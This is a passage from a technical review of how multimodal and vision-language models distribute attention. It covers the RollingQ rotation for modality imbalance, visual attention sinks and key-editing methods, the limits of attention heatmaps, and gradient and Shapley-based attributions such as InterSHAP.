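$$q_b=\left(\alpha\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\bar k^a]}{\|\mathbb{E}[\bar k^a]\|}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\bar k^v]}{\|\mathbb{E}[\bar k^v]\|}\right)\|\mathbb{E}[q]\|,\qquad \alpha=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(-\rho\,\mathrm{AIR})\right]$$

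$\alpha$ is a mixing proportion, not an attention weight, and $\rho$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the algorithm reacts. Suppose the average cosines are 0.6 for audio and 0.1 for the picture, so the rate is 0.5. With $\rho=1$, $\alpha$ is 0.27, and the anchor is 27% audio direction and 73% visual direction. As the query leans further towards the audio, the anchor moves closer to the visual keys.

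The algorithm then computes a matrix that rotates the current query to the anchor. The mixture is shorter than the original query unless the two key directions coincide, so a rotation can match only its direction. Training then continues with the matrix fixed and the rest of the query trainable. The visual tokens now get more attention, so the visual encoder gets more correction.

The audio's attention share drops at each rotation and then climbs again, so the rotation only interrupts the loop. Ni and colleagues expected the climb because the audio features are still more informative at that point, and they take it as a sign that the model can still learn where to attend. Without a limit, the algorithm would rotate the query about three to five times, but frequent changes made training unstable, so they allowed one rotation on CREMA-D and CMU-MOSEI and three on Kinetic-Sound.

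The method, called RollingQ, uses a matrix that adds only about 1% to the number of parameters. The matrix stays fixed after training, so the model has no separate noise detector and can respond to a bad soundtrack only through the keys.

### What the rotation changed

After the rotation, replacing the audio with noise clearly lowered attention to the audio and raised attention to the picture. In the plot of keys, noise was now further from the query than the average key of either modality. Accuracy on clean data also improved.

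| Accuracy (%) | CREMA-D | Kinetic-Sound | CMU-MOSEI (picture and text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 47.6 | 53.9 | – |
| Picture alone | 36.3 | 57.0 | 47.1 |
| Text alone | – | – | 60.9 |
| Features joined end to end | 49.3 | 68.0 | 62.8 |
| One attention layer | 48.8 | 67.0 | 62.7 |
| One attention layer, with rotation | 51.9 | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| Two attention layers | 51.5 | 69.1 | 62.2 |
| Two attention layers, with rotation | 52.2 | 70.1 | 62.9 |

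The gains are modest, from 0.5 to 3.1 points with one layer and from 0.7 to 1.0 with two, but they recur across settings. On CREMA-D, the rotation helped at three batch sizes (by 0.7 to 3.1 points) and with a different kind of encoder (raising the score from 60.8 to 62.6). On Kinetic-Sound, it helped with encoders of two, four and six layers. Going from four encoder layers to six raised the ordinary model's score from 67.0 to 73.6, far more than the rotation did. An older method that rebalances the training of a model with joined features reached 51.2 on CREMA-D and 68.2 on Kinetic-Sound, which means much of the benefit is available without repairing attention.

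Ni and colleagues measured how well attention responds to noise by computing the correlation between the attention score and whether the input was noise. The rotation raised this correlation from 0.44 to 0.78 on Kinetic-Sound and from 0.52 to 0.76 on CREMA-D.

The correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 are well above zero, so even the unrepaired model's attention depended on whether the audio was noise. If half the inputs were noise, a correlation of 0.44 means that the average scores for clean and noisy clips differed by about one within-group standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.78 means a difference of about two and a half. It is therefore too strong to describe the original preference as holding "regardless of data characteristics", as the paper does. The constructed example above, where the share falls from 0.88 to 0.73, is probably closer to what happened.

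A correlation also doesn't measure how far attention moved. If the audio's share fell from 0.90 to 0.89 every time noise replaced the sound, the correlation would be nearly perfect, yet 89% of the attention would still go to noise. The plots of average attention before and after the rotation are better evidence of the size of the change.

All four correlations are positive, which is puzzling. If the score is the attention on the audio and noise is coded as 1, a positive correlation means that noise gets more attention, which contradicts the plot for the repaired model. Ni and colleagues may have coded clean inputs as 1 or used the attention on the picture, but they don't explain the sign in either the main text or the appendix. *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026) reports negative correlations of −0.29 and −0.64 on two datasets,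 because in that system attention to a modality falls as its corruption rises.

### Accuracy when the soundtrack is noisy

The rotation also made the model more robust on Kinetic-Sound, with noise in the audio at test time:

| Noise level | Accuracy without rotation (%) | Accuracy with rotation (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 67.0 | 69.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 5.3 |
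| 0.75 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 4.3 |
| 1.00 | 34.7 | 40.6 | 5.9 |

Ni and colleagues take the noise levels from *MultiBench* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for multimodal models. They say this test perturbs the audio, whereas the attention test replaced it, so some usable sound may remain even at level 1.00. At that level the repaired model leads by 5.9 points, compared with 2.3 points on clean clips.

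Both models do poorly compared with a model trained on the picture alone, which scores 57.0%. The repaired model is barely better than that at a noise level of 0.50 and 16.4 points worse at 1.00. If the fusion step moved all its attention from a ruined soundtrack to a well-trained visual encoder, the model should do about as well as vision alone.

An experiment in the appendix helps explain the shortfall. Ni and colleagues masked one modality in the trained model by forcing its attention to zero. With the audio masked, the unrepaired model scored 40.3% from the picture and the repaired one 42.1%. Even with no attention on the audio, the jointly trained models scored about 15 to 17 points lower than the model trained on the picture alone.

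At the highest noise level, the unrepaired model is 22.3 points below vision alone. With the audio masked, it is still 16.7 points below, so roughly 5.6 points of the loss come from attending to the noise. For the repaired model, the gap is 14.9 points with the audio masked, and attending to the noise adds about 1.5. The rotation removed most of the harm from attending to noise but recovered little of the visual ability that the model had failed to learn. Masking is itself an unfamiliar condition for a model trained on both inputs, so some of the 15 to 17 points may reflect that rather than a poor visual encoder. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly improve the encoders' features and suggest combining it with methods that do.

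The masking result also helps in judging whether the attention plot is wrong about the unrepaired model. Accuracy was lower with noise in the audio (34.7%) than with the audio masked (40.3%), so the noise did influence predictions. In that respect, the large audio share is an accurate sign of a misled model. But the model still got more than a third of the clips right, whereas guessing among 31 classes would give about 3%. Unless much of the sound survived the noise, most of the information behind those correct answers came from the picture, which received the smaller share of attention.

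### Why the audio, if the picture is more accurate?

Ni and colleagues write that the model comes to favour the modality with higher-quality features. This fits the single-modality results on CREMA-D, where audio alone gets 47.6% accuracy and the picture alone gets 36.3%. But on Kinetic-Sound, the model favours the audio even though the picture alone is more accurate (57.0% against 53.9%).

Inside the jointly trained model the order is reversed, with the audio path alone getting 46.6% and the visual path alone 40.3%. We would expect this from the feedback loop if the audio got ahead early and the visual encoder was then undertrained. "Higher quality" therefore describes the features after joint training and can't explain why the audio first took the lead.

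The greedy learner hypothesis explains this better because it concerns the speed of learning, not the final accuracy. A spectrogram of a drum or a lawnmower may give a few easy cues early on, while the frames take longer to learn from but end up more useful. Comparing the learning curves of the two single-modality models over the first few epochs could test this, but Ni and colleagues report only final accuracies. The hypothesis was also originally narrower in scope. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* states it for networks trained on a sum of separate losses, one per modality, whereas the analysis in *RollingQ* assumes one shared loss.

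A similar imbalance appears on the same dataset when networks are trained from scratch, so pre-training on photographs is not needed to produce it. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) reports that jointly trained networks with convolutional encoders reached 64.3% overall, with 53.8% for the audio part and 36.6% for the video part.

Fused models can come to rely on only some of their inputs, a problem researchers call modality collapse, and attention isn't required for this to happen. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) cites observations of it across a wide range of fusion strategies. Attention weights may strengthen the imbalance in the way Ni and colleagues describe, but a model that simply joins its features can also neglect a modality, and it has no attention plot to reveal this.

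### Averaged scores and single layers

The theory simplifies attention by adding up a modality's scores before the softmax. The modality's actual share of attention depends on the sum of the exponentials of those scores, so a few high scores count for much more than they do in the average. If two audio tokens score 3 and −3 and two image tokens both score 0, the average is 0 for each modality, yet the audio gets 91% of the attention. The Attention Imbalance Rate can therefore be zero even when attention is unbalanced.

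The assumption of equal token counts is also questionable. The spectrograms for Kinetic-Sound measure 257 by 1,004 points, which gives 992 patches at the usual size of 16 by 16. Three frames at the usual 224 by 224 pixels give 588 patches. If all of these tokens reach the fusion layer, the audio would get 63% of the attention even if every token had the same score. Token counts can't explain why noise keys are closer to the query than visual keys, but they may account for some of the excess attention to audio.

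Ni and colleagues also tested how much the learned weights matter by replacing the attention scores with averages. The unrepaired model's accuracy rose by 1.2 points on Kinetic-Sound, which supports the view that its learned weights were lowering accuracy, but it fell by 2.3 points on CREMA-D. The repaired model lost less than a point, which they interpret as robustness. It could equally mean that the repaired weights add little to accuracy on clean clips.

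For a model with two fusion layers, they interpret a similar test in the opposite way. They averaged out selected parts of the attention matrix, such as the attention between modalities. The repaired model lost 6.3 to 8.0 points and the unrepaired one lost 1.3 to 4.3, which they treat as evidence that the repaired model makes fuller use of both modalities. Both interpretations are possible, but a small loss can't support the method in one test and a large loss in the other without an explanation of why the tests differ.

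The theory covers a single attention layer. With more layers, the class token already contains information from the clip when it forms its later queries, so those queries are no longer fixed. To apply the rotation to two layers, Ni and colleagues trained the layers one after the other, each time rotating the query in the layer that was then last.

They also tried fusing earlier, starting from the second, third or fourth layer of a four-layer network on CREMA-D. Earlier fusion reduced the difference between the encoders' gradients and made attention more balanced, though attention also fluctuated more. The rotation improved accuracy by 2.3 points when fusion began at the fourth layer, but by only 0.2 when it began at the second. This suggests that the feedback loop is mainly a problem of late fusion, where each encoder works alone until the end. But balanced attention didn't lead to good accuracy.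 All six models scored between 41.1% and 43.7%, below the 47.6% that audio alone achieved in the main experiments.

A deeper network tested with missing inputs also kept attending to them. In *MERP*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer fusion transformer on complete text, video and audio from CMU-MOSEI. They replaced one or two modalities with zeros and measured the ratio of the attention those positions received to what they would receive if attention were spread evenly. With one modality zeroed, the ratio rose from 1.05 in the first layer to 1.24 in the last. If the three modalities have equal numbers of tokens, as in the paper's main experiments, the zeroed one gets about 41% of the attention in the last layer instead of 33%.

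The reported ratio rises from 1.17 to 1.60 when two modalities are emptied. If attention were spread evenly, two of three equally long modalities would receive two thirds of it, so the ratio couldn't exceed 1.5 even if they received all of it. Either the sequences had different lengths in this test or the figure is wrong. The result for one emptied modality doesn't have this problem, but it also comes from replacing the input with zeros rather than noise. Zeros produce the same input at every position, and a trained network could treat such tokens quite differently from random ones. Zhao and colleagues also averaged over the queries of all tokens, not just the one used for the prediction.

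Separated keys also occur in much larger models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, examined three vision-language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which give text answers to questions about images. They measured the distance between sets of keys with a statistic that is near 0 when two sets have the same distribution. In the first layer of the language model, the distance was 0.57 to 0.95 between image keys and text keys, but at most 0.09 between two halves of the image keys or two halves of the text keys.

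Zheng and colleagues argue that queries shaped by language training match text keys better than image keys, which would draw attention away from the image. If so, the gap would have a different origin from the one in *RollingQ*, because the language model learned from text before it received any images. The measured distance between the text and image keys supports the claim that they are separated, but it doesn't show which set is closer to the query, so the claim that queries match text keys better still needs to be tested.

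## Why do vision-language models attend to image regions irrelevant to the question?

A vision-language model can also attend to irrelevant regions within a single, intact image. If a user asks about a knife on a table, the brightest spot on the heatmap (the attention weights drawn over the picture) might be a bare patch of wall, and the same patch might be brightest when the user asks about a cup. Image tokens that receive high attention regardless of the question are called attention sinks, and in many of the models researchers have tested, the answer barely depends on them.

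In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, a small network called a projector converts the vectors into tokens, and a language model processes those tokens in one sequence with the instructions and the question. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A heatmap usually shows the attention weights from the words of the question or answer to the image tokens.

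### Sinks in language models

Researchers first noticed attention sinks in text-only language models. The most common is the marker that opens the text, but commas, full stops and line breaks can also become sinks. A sink's hidden state (the vector passed from layer to layer) contains very large numbers in a few fixed dimensions. Its key matches almost any query, and its value is close to zero, so a head that puts most of its weight on a sink adds almost nothing to the output.

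### The same image tokens for every word

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew attention heatmaps for different words in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. They found that some irrelevant image tokens received high attention weights at the same positions whatever the word was.

The hidden states of these tokens spike at positions 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. The opening marker spikes at the same two positions, but relevant image tokens do not. In other models the spikes occur at different positions, but in each case they match those of the underlying language model. Kang and colleagues therefore think visual sinks arise from a mechanism the language model already had.

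They turned this into a score for a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries:

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\,\in\,\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i}x[i]^2}}$$

An image token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20. At that threshold, one of the vector's 4,096 entries accounts for about a tenth of its squared length.

A token's location is a much weaker clue to whether it is a sink. In one set of labelled photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens.

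### What masking can show

To test whether the sinks matter, Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it significantly. They also measured the length of each token's weighted contribution to the text tokens, which was much smaller for sinks than for other image tokens.

Images repeat information much as documents do, but repetition alone doesn't explain why masking the sinks caused no harm, because masking random patches did.

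But masking blocks only the direct route from a sink to the text. Image tokens later in the sequence can still attend to the sink and pass its information to the text. Masking also shifts the sink's attention weight onto other tokens. The average score can stay the same even if the model does better on some questions and worse on others.

### Moving the attention elsewhere

If the attention on sinks is wasted, a model might do better with that attention moved to the rest of the image. Kang and colleagues' method, Visual Attention Redistribution, reallocates it in two steps without retraining the model.

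The method first selects heads that seem to process the image. A head qualifies if at least 0.2 of its attention goes to image tokens and a large enough fraction of that goes to tokens other than sinks. The required fraction is 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for tests of hallucination (describing things that aren't in the picture) and 0.9 for tests of detailed vision.

In the selected heads, the method then takes 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks, and divides it among the ordinary image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Suppose a head's attention is 0.40 on the opening marker, 0.05 on image sinks, 0.35 on ordinary image tokens and 0.20 on other text. The head meets the 0.8 rule because ordinary image tokens receive 0.35 of the 0.40 on all image tokens, or 0.875. The method moves 60% of the 0.45 on sinks, or 0.27, which raises the ordinary image tokens from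 0.35 to 0.62.

Scores rose on every benchmark for all six models, mostly by small amounts. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA (questions about everyday scenes) and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz (questions from blind people about their own photographs). Its score rose from 3.3 to 9.3 on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that vision encoders tend to confuse. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained only 0.2 points on GQA. The results include no measure of random variation, and the settings were chosen using a tenth of the same benchmark questions.

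The choice of heads matters. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

### A shared key direction

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied what turns an image token into an attention sink. They tested ten models from four families on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. Each object has a box around it that typically covers less than half a percent of the image tokens.

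For each image token, they averaged the attention from the question over all heads and divided by the total for the image. With $n$ image tokens, an even split would give each one $1/n$. They call a token a visual sink if it receives at least 100 times that share and lies outside the box. This threshold is about 3% of the image attention in Qwen3-VL, which has about 3,300 tokens per image, and about 9% in Gemma-4, which has about 1,080.

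In seven of the ten models, a few sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the image attention at the layer where they were strongest. In the other three, the share was 2% to 12%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks in the later layers stayed almost the same.

The language model seems to affect the sink share more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models, and the sink share is 2% in the first and 24% in the second. Model size also has an effect, since Qwen3-VL's sink share is 66% with eight billion parameters and 12% with two billion.

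Zhang and colleagues then compared the key of each image token with the key of the text sink, the text token that draws the most attention from the question. Their measure is a centred cosine:

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\|k_j-\bar k\|\,\|k_t-\bar k\|}$$

Here $k_j$ is the image token's key, $k_t$ is the text sink's key and $\bar k$ is the average image key. Subtracting the average removes what the image keys have in common. The result is 1 when the image token's key and the text sink's key differ from the average in the same direction.

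This measure separated sinks from other image tokens with an AUC of at least 0.99 (1 is perfect) in all seven models. The size of the hidden state, which is close to the measure Kang and colleagues used, worked well in the Qwen3-VL models but had an AUC of only 0.25 in one Gemma-4 model. Even an AUC of 0.99 can leave many false alarms among a thousand tokens, and in Gemma-4 many ordinary tokens had a higher cosine than the sinks.

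Editing the keys of image tokens showed that the keys' direction causes the attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image sinks received 68% of the image attention on 20 test images. Removing the text sink's direction from their keys reduced this to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Zhang and colleagues also gave eight random image tokens a copy of the text sink's key. Those tokens received 91% to 97% of the image attention in the four models they tested.

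### Removing the sinks

To remove sinks throughout a model, Zhang and colleagues edit every image key whose centred cosine exceeds 0.5. They skip any layer where more than 2% of the image tokens pass this test. With $\hat u$ for the direction of the text sink's key, the edit is

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\left(k_j\cdot\hat u-\operatorname{median}_{i}\,(k_i\cdot\hat u)\right)\hat u$$

where the median runs over all image tokens. A sink's key then has a typical amount of the text sink's direction and is otherwise unchanged. The queries and values stay as they were.

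The table shows the results on V\*. The sink share comes from the layer where it peaks, and the next column is an average over the layers examined.

| Model | Sinks' share of image attention (%) | Most-attended image token on the queried object (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 |
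| Pixtral-12B | 76 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63 | 1 → 0 | 68 → 65 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 66 | 0 → 0 | 44 → 44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 81 | 0 → 0 | 39 → 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 28 → 23 | 68 → 61 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | 60 → 59 | 64 → 61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2 | 59 → 59 | 70 → 71 |

In the first four models, the heatmap changes completely, but accuracy changes by at most three points. The edited and unedited models also give the same answer to 94–99% of the questions, which is stronger evidence than similar accuracy.

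The freed attention went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The queried object received as much attention as before and ranked highest only because the sinks no longer outranked it. This also makes attention shares hard to interpret, because in InternVL3.5-8B about a fifth of the question's attention moved from the image to a text token and the answers hardly changed.

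The sinks in these four models have little effect because their value vectors are small and mostly point in the same direction as the text sink's. At the peak layer, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the image attention, but the length of their contribution was only 3% to 16% of the attention output's length.

The edit lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 7 points on V\* and by 13 to 14 points on another high-resolution benchmark. Zhang and colleagues traced this to an early layer, where the edit changed weakly aligned tokens and created a new attention sink. When they left the first quarter of the layers unedited, accuracy on V\* was 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

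They also tried discarding image tokens partway through Qwen3-VL-8B, keeping only the half or quarter that received the most attention. The answers were identical, with 73% accuracy, whether the sinks were kept or discarded. But every version of this test discarded at least half of the image tokens without changing an answer. The model may already have moved the relevant information into other tokens by that depth, so the test is weak evidence about sinks in particular.

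### Is sink attention worth redirecting?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea of a budget by spreading the sinks' attention over the other image tokens. Attention to the queried object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both models.

This appears to contradict Kang and colleagues, but the two experiments moved different attention. Kang and colleagues also took attention from text sinks, whereas Zhang and colleagues took it only from image tokens. Under the 0.8 rule, image sinks hold at most a fifth of the image attention in the selected heads. Moving 60% of that can increase the attention on ordinary image tokens by at most 15%. Any larger increase must come from the text sinks, as most of it did in the example above. (The looser rule for hallucination tests allows up to 60%.)

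The gains in *See What You Are Told* may therefore come largely from moving attention from text to image. This would be consistent with visual sinks being irrelevant to the answer. It might also explain why redistribution in every head ruined LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance but barely affected the newer models, where the text sinks kept their attention.

The null result is also not very precise. Each V\* question counts for half a percentage point, so the test could easily miss a gain of one or two points, about what Kang and colleagues found on many benchmarks.

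The text sink's direction also seems to affect how much attention other tokens receive. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found that the keys of ordinary image and question tokens point partly along this direction or against it. Strengthening a positive component along this direction raised the attention a token received on average, and strengthening a negative one lowered it. Their method, SHRINK, partly removes this component from every key in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or to the question.

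SHRINK raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.8 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.5 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On five of the benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 3.9 points with all keys edited and 2.4 with only the text sink's key edited. These gains are consistent with the finding that removing visual sinks leaves answers unchanged, because SHRINK also changes how ordinary tokens compete with each other.

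Part of the largest gain may have little to do with vision. On VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about spatial relations, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 42.6% before the edit, which is worse than guessing, and 53.4% after it. Zhu and colleagues counted unfinished or ambiguous answers as wrong, so a model could improve just by finishing more of its answers. More attention to the image doesn't explain the gains either, since attention rose more in Gemma-3-4B than in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but accuracy rose more in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

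Other methods change attention to sinks in opposite ways. *RAR* (Kan, 2026) reported gains on 20 benchmarks from training that weakens heads dominated by sinks. *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, 2025) reduced hallucination by copying the attention pattern of the head with the densest visual sinks to other heads in the early layers. Improvement after changing attention to sinks is therefore poor evidence that the original attention was a mistake.

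### Sinks that affect the answer

Gemma-4 is an exception to the finding that sinks contribute little. Most of its layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of the tokens just before it. On V\*, the image takes up so many tokens that the question tokens can't attend to the text sink in those layers, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead.

When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window, the image's share of attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Most of the difference went to the text before the image. The smaller image was also coarser, so the window may not explain the whole drop.

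Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. At the peak layer, the sinks' contribution was at least as long a vector as the whole attention output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Without the sinks, the output pointed in a very different direction.

This shows that the sinks affect what these layers compute, but not that they carry information about the image, because a token could pass on a large vector that is nearly the same for every image. The accuracy figures in the table can't settle this, because the key edit barely weakened Gemma-4's sinks.

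### Do sinks carry meaning?

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are two kinds of visual sink, one of which is useful. Some sinks form inside the language model, as Kang and colleagues described. Others come from the vision encoder, which typically produces three to five vectors of unusually large magnitude per image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average share of attention was 1.13% for a sink from the encoder, 1.27% for one from the language model, and 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

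Luo and colleagues passed encoder sinks through the language model in isolation and recorded the resulting words. For pictures of cats, the sinks often produced words related to cats, much more often than ordinary tokens did. A model given only the encoder sinks did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole. Removing the sinks improved performance on questions about details in complex pictures.

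They suggest that Kang and colleagues may have mixed up the two kinds of sink. But encoder sinks spike at different positions (982, 2494 and 3263), so a test based on positions 1415 and 2533 would probably miss many of them. If so, the masking result holds for language-model sinks but doesn't show whether encoder sinks are useful.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, found information in both kinds of sink. They trained linear classifiers to predict facts about artificial scenes from the hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Predictions from sinks were better than predictions from five randomly chosen ordinary tokens, especially for the number of objects.

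Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. A sink's hidden state may contain information about the whole scene even if the value that attention passes on is close to zero. This would reconcile Choi and colleagues' result with the small contributions that Kang and colleagues measured in the same model.

One experiment tested directly whether the model uses encoder sinks by multiplying their keys by one number and the keys of all other image tokens by another, one layer at a time. On fine-grained questions, the best setting raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points. On questions about the overall scene, even the best settings lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.3 points, depending on the layer.

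Choi and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the task. However, both multipliers are 1 in the unmodified model, while in the experiments they always summed to 1, so every setting also shrank at least some image keys. That shrinkage, rather than the change in balance, may have caused the losses. The gains come from the best of 11 settings, chosen on the test questions. When a small network learned the multipliers from other data, the gain at the best single layer was 0.7 points on one benchmark and 2.1 on the other.

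### Reading a heatmap

High attention to a patch far from the queried object is weak evidence that the model used that patch. In Qwen3-VL-8B or Pixtral-12B, the patch is probably an attention sink with little effect on the answer. In Gemma-4 it may have a large effect, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B it may contain a summary of the scene.

The choice of layer matters just as much. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the queried object at the layer where attention sinks peak, but at the best layer it was on the object for 80% of the images, without any editing. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the early and final layers highlight nearly the same regions for every prompt, while the regions highlighted by the middle layers change with the prompt. A heatmap from the last layer, or an average over all layers, can therefore hide a link between question and image that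 is clear in a middle layer.

Deleting the brightest spots from the attention map is an unreliable fix. Zhang and colleagues erased every image token that received more than 100 times an even share of the attention. In the later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, the top token was then on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% after the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the object itself, and erasing them lowered that rate from 62% to 50%.

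Heatmaps also usually show only how attention is divided among image regions, which hides how little attention the image can receive in total. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink received 74% of the question's attention, leaving at most about a quarter for all the image tokens together.

Attention sinks cause practical problems when another program uses the attention map. Zhang and colleagues built a system that crops the most-attended region and shows it to the model again when the model is uncertain. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the queried object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the edited map. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark where they tried both maps, showing the model the crop raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the edited map.

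## Do gradient and Shapley attributions do better when one modality is irrelevant?

Some gradient and Shapley attributions do better. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on image-text pairs in which only one modality determined the label. Multiplying each input by its gradient identified the right modality for 94% of pairs when the image determined the label, but for only 12% when the text did. Methods based on Shapley values scored from 28% to 100%. The two that scored 100% treat a whole modality as one unit, while the others score its pieces and combine the scores.

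### Input times gradient

The simplest gradient attribution is

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $x_i$ is one input number, such as the brightness of a pixel or one entry in a word's vector. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $a_i$ is exactly how much the score would fall if $x_i$ became zero.

Neural networks aren't weighted sums, and a gradient only describes what happens under very small changes. Suppose a score rises with the evidence in the audio until that evidence reaches 1, then stays flat. At an evidence level of 3 the gradient is zero, so the audio gets no credit, even though removing it would reduce the score to zero. Gradients can also give too much credit to an input that barely matters, which is the more relevant error for noisy and irrelevant inputs. An input $x$ that adds $0.01\sin(100x)$ to the score can have a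 gradient as large as 1, yet it can't change the score by more than 0.02.

Integrated gradients fixes the problem with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. But Amit and colleagues point out that its results are noisy and depend on the reference.

### The Shapley value and the interaction term

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

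$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ are real and each of the others is replaced. The bracket is the change in output from adding input $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has together. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with every input replaced. Inputs that contribute equally get equal values, and an input's value in a sum of two games is the sum of its values in each. An input that never changes the output gets zero. This last property is the attractive one here, because attention doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a modality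 that the model ignores.

In a constructed example with a picture and a soundtrack, the score for "dog" is 0 with both replaced, 2.0 with only the picture, 0.5 with only the audio, and 3.1 with both. The audio adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.8. The picture's is 2.3. But the two modalities add only 2.5 when each is used alone, and the remaining 0.6 appears only when they are together. This is the interaction term:

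$$\Delta = v(\{a,p\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{p\})+v(\varnothing)=3.1-0.5-2.0+0=0.6$$

The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each modality, which is why the audio gets 0.8 rather than 0.5. When two modalities carry the same information, the interaction is usually negative. If the score with both were 2.2, the interaction would be −0.3 and the audio's Shapley value would drop to 0.35. In a task like the heart-and-brain scenario in BioSync, where neither signal is useful alone, nearly the whole effect is interaction, and a plain Shapley split would attribute half of the effect to each modality.

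### Separating interactions: InterSHAP

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) proposed InterSHAP, which reports the interaction separately. It treats each modality as one player, so two modalities require only four combinations of real and replaced inputs. In the example above, InterSHAP would give 2.0 to the picture, 0.5 to the audio and 0.6 to the interaction, which is 19% of the total.

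The InterSHAP paper tested the method on artificial data where the right answer was known. The label was the exclusive-or of two hidden bits, so it was 1 when exactly one bit was 1. In one dataset, each modality carried one bit, so only the combination was useful. In another, one modality carried both bits and the other was random. For the exact exclusive-or function, InterSHAP put the interaction between modalities at 99.7% in the first dataset and 0% in the second. For neural networks trained on the same data, the figures were 98.0% and 0.2%, and the random modality in the second dataset got almost no credit.

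Planted ground truth of this kind provides a stronger test than checking whether two attribution methods agree, since both could be wrong. However, the test works only if the trained network has learned the planted rule. Amit and colleagues ran a simpler version to test a measure based on information theory. They used a known formula to compute an output from two random numbers, then checked that the credit moved towards the number with the larger coefficient.

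Wenderoth and colleagues also trained a network on data with random labels. It performed at chance, and InterSHAP attributed 58% of its behaviour to interactions. That attribution may still be accurate, because the network's output did depend on its inputs, even though this didn't help it predict the labels.

InterSHAP's dataset-level score averages each signed term over all samples before taking absolute values. If the audio raised the score by 1 for half of the clips and lowered it by 1 for the rest, the audio's contribution would be zero. The per-sample version takes absolute values first, which avoids this cancellation but keeps errors that would otherwise average out. For the exact exclusive-or function, it gave an interaction of 1.8% when the true value was 0%.

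### Adding up tokens: MM-SHAP

A different approach is to compute a Shapley value for every word and image patch and then add them up by modality. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, define the text's share as

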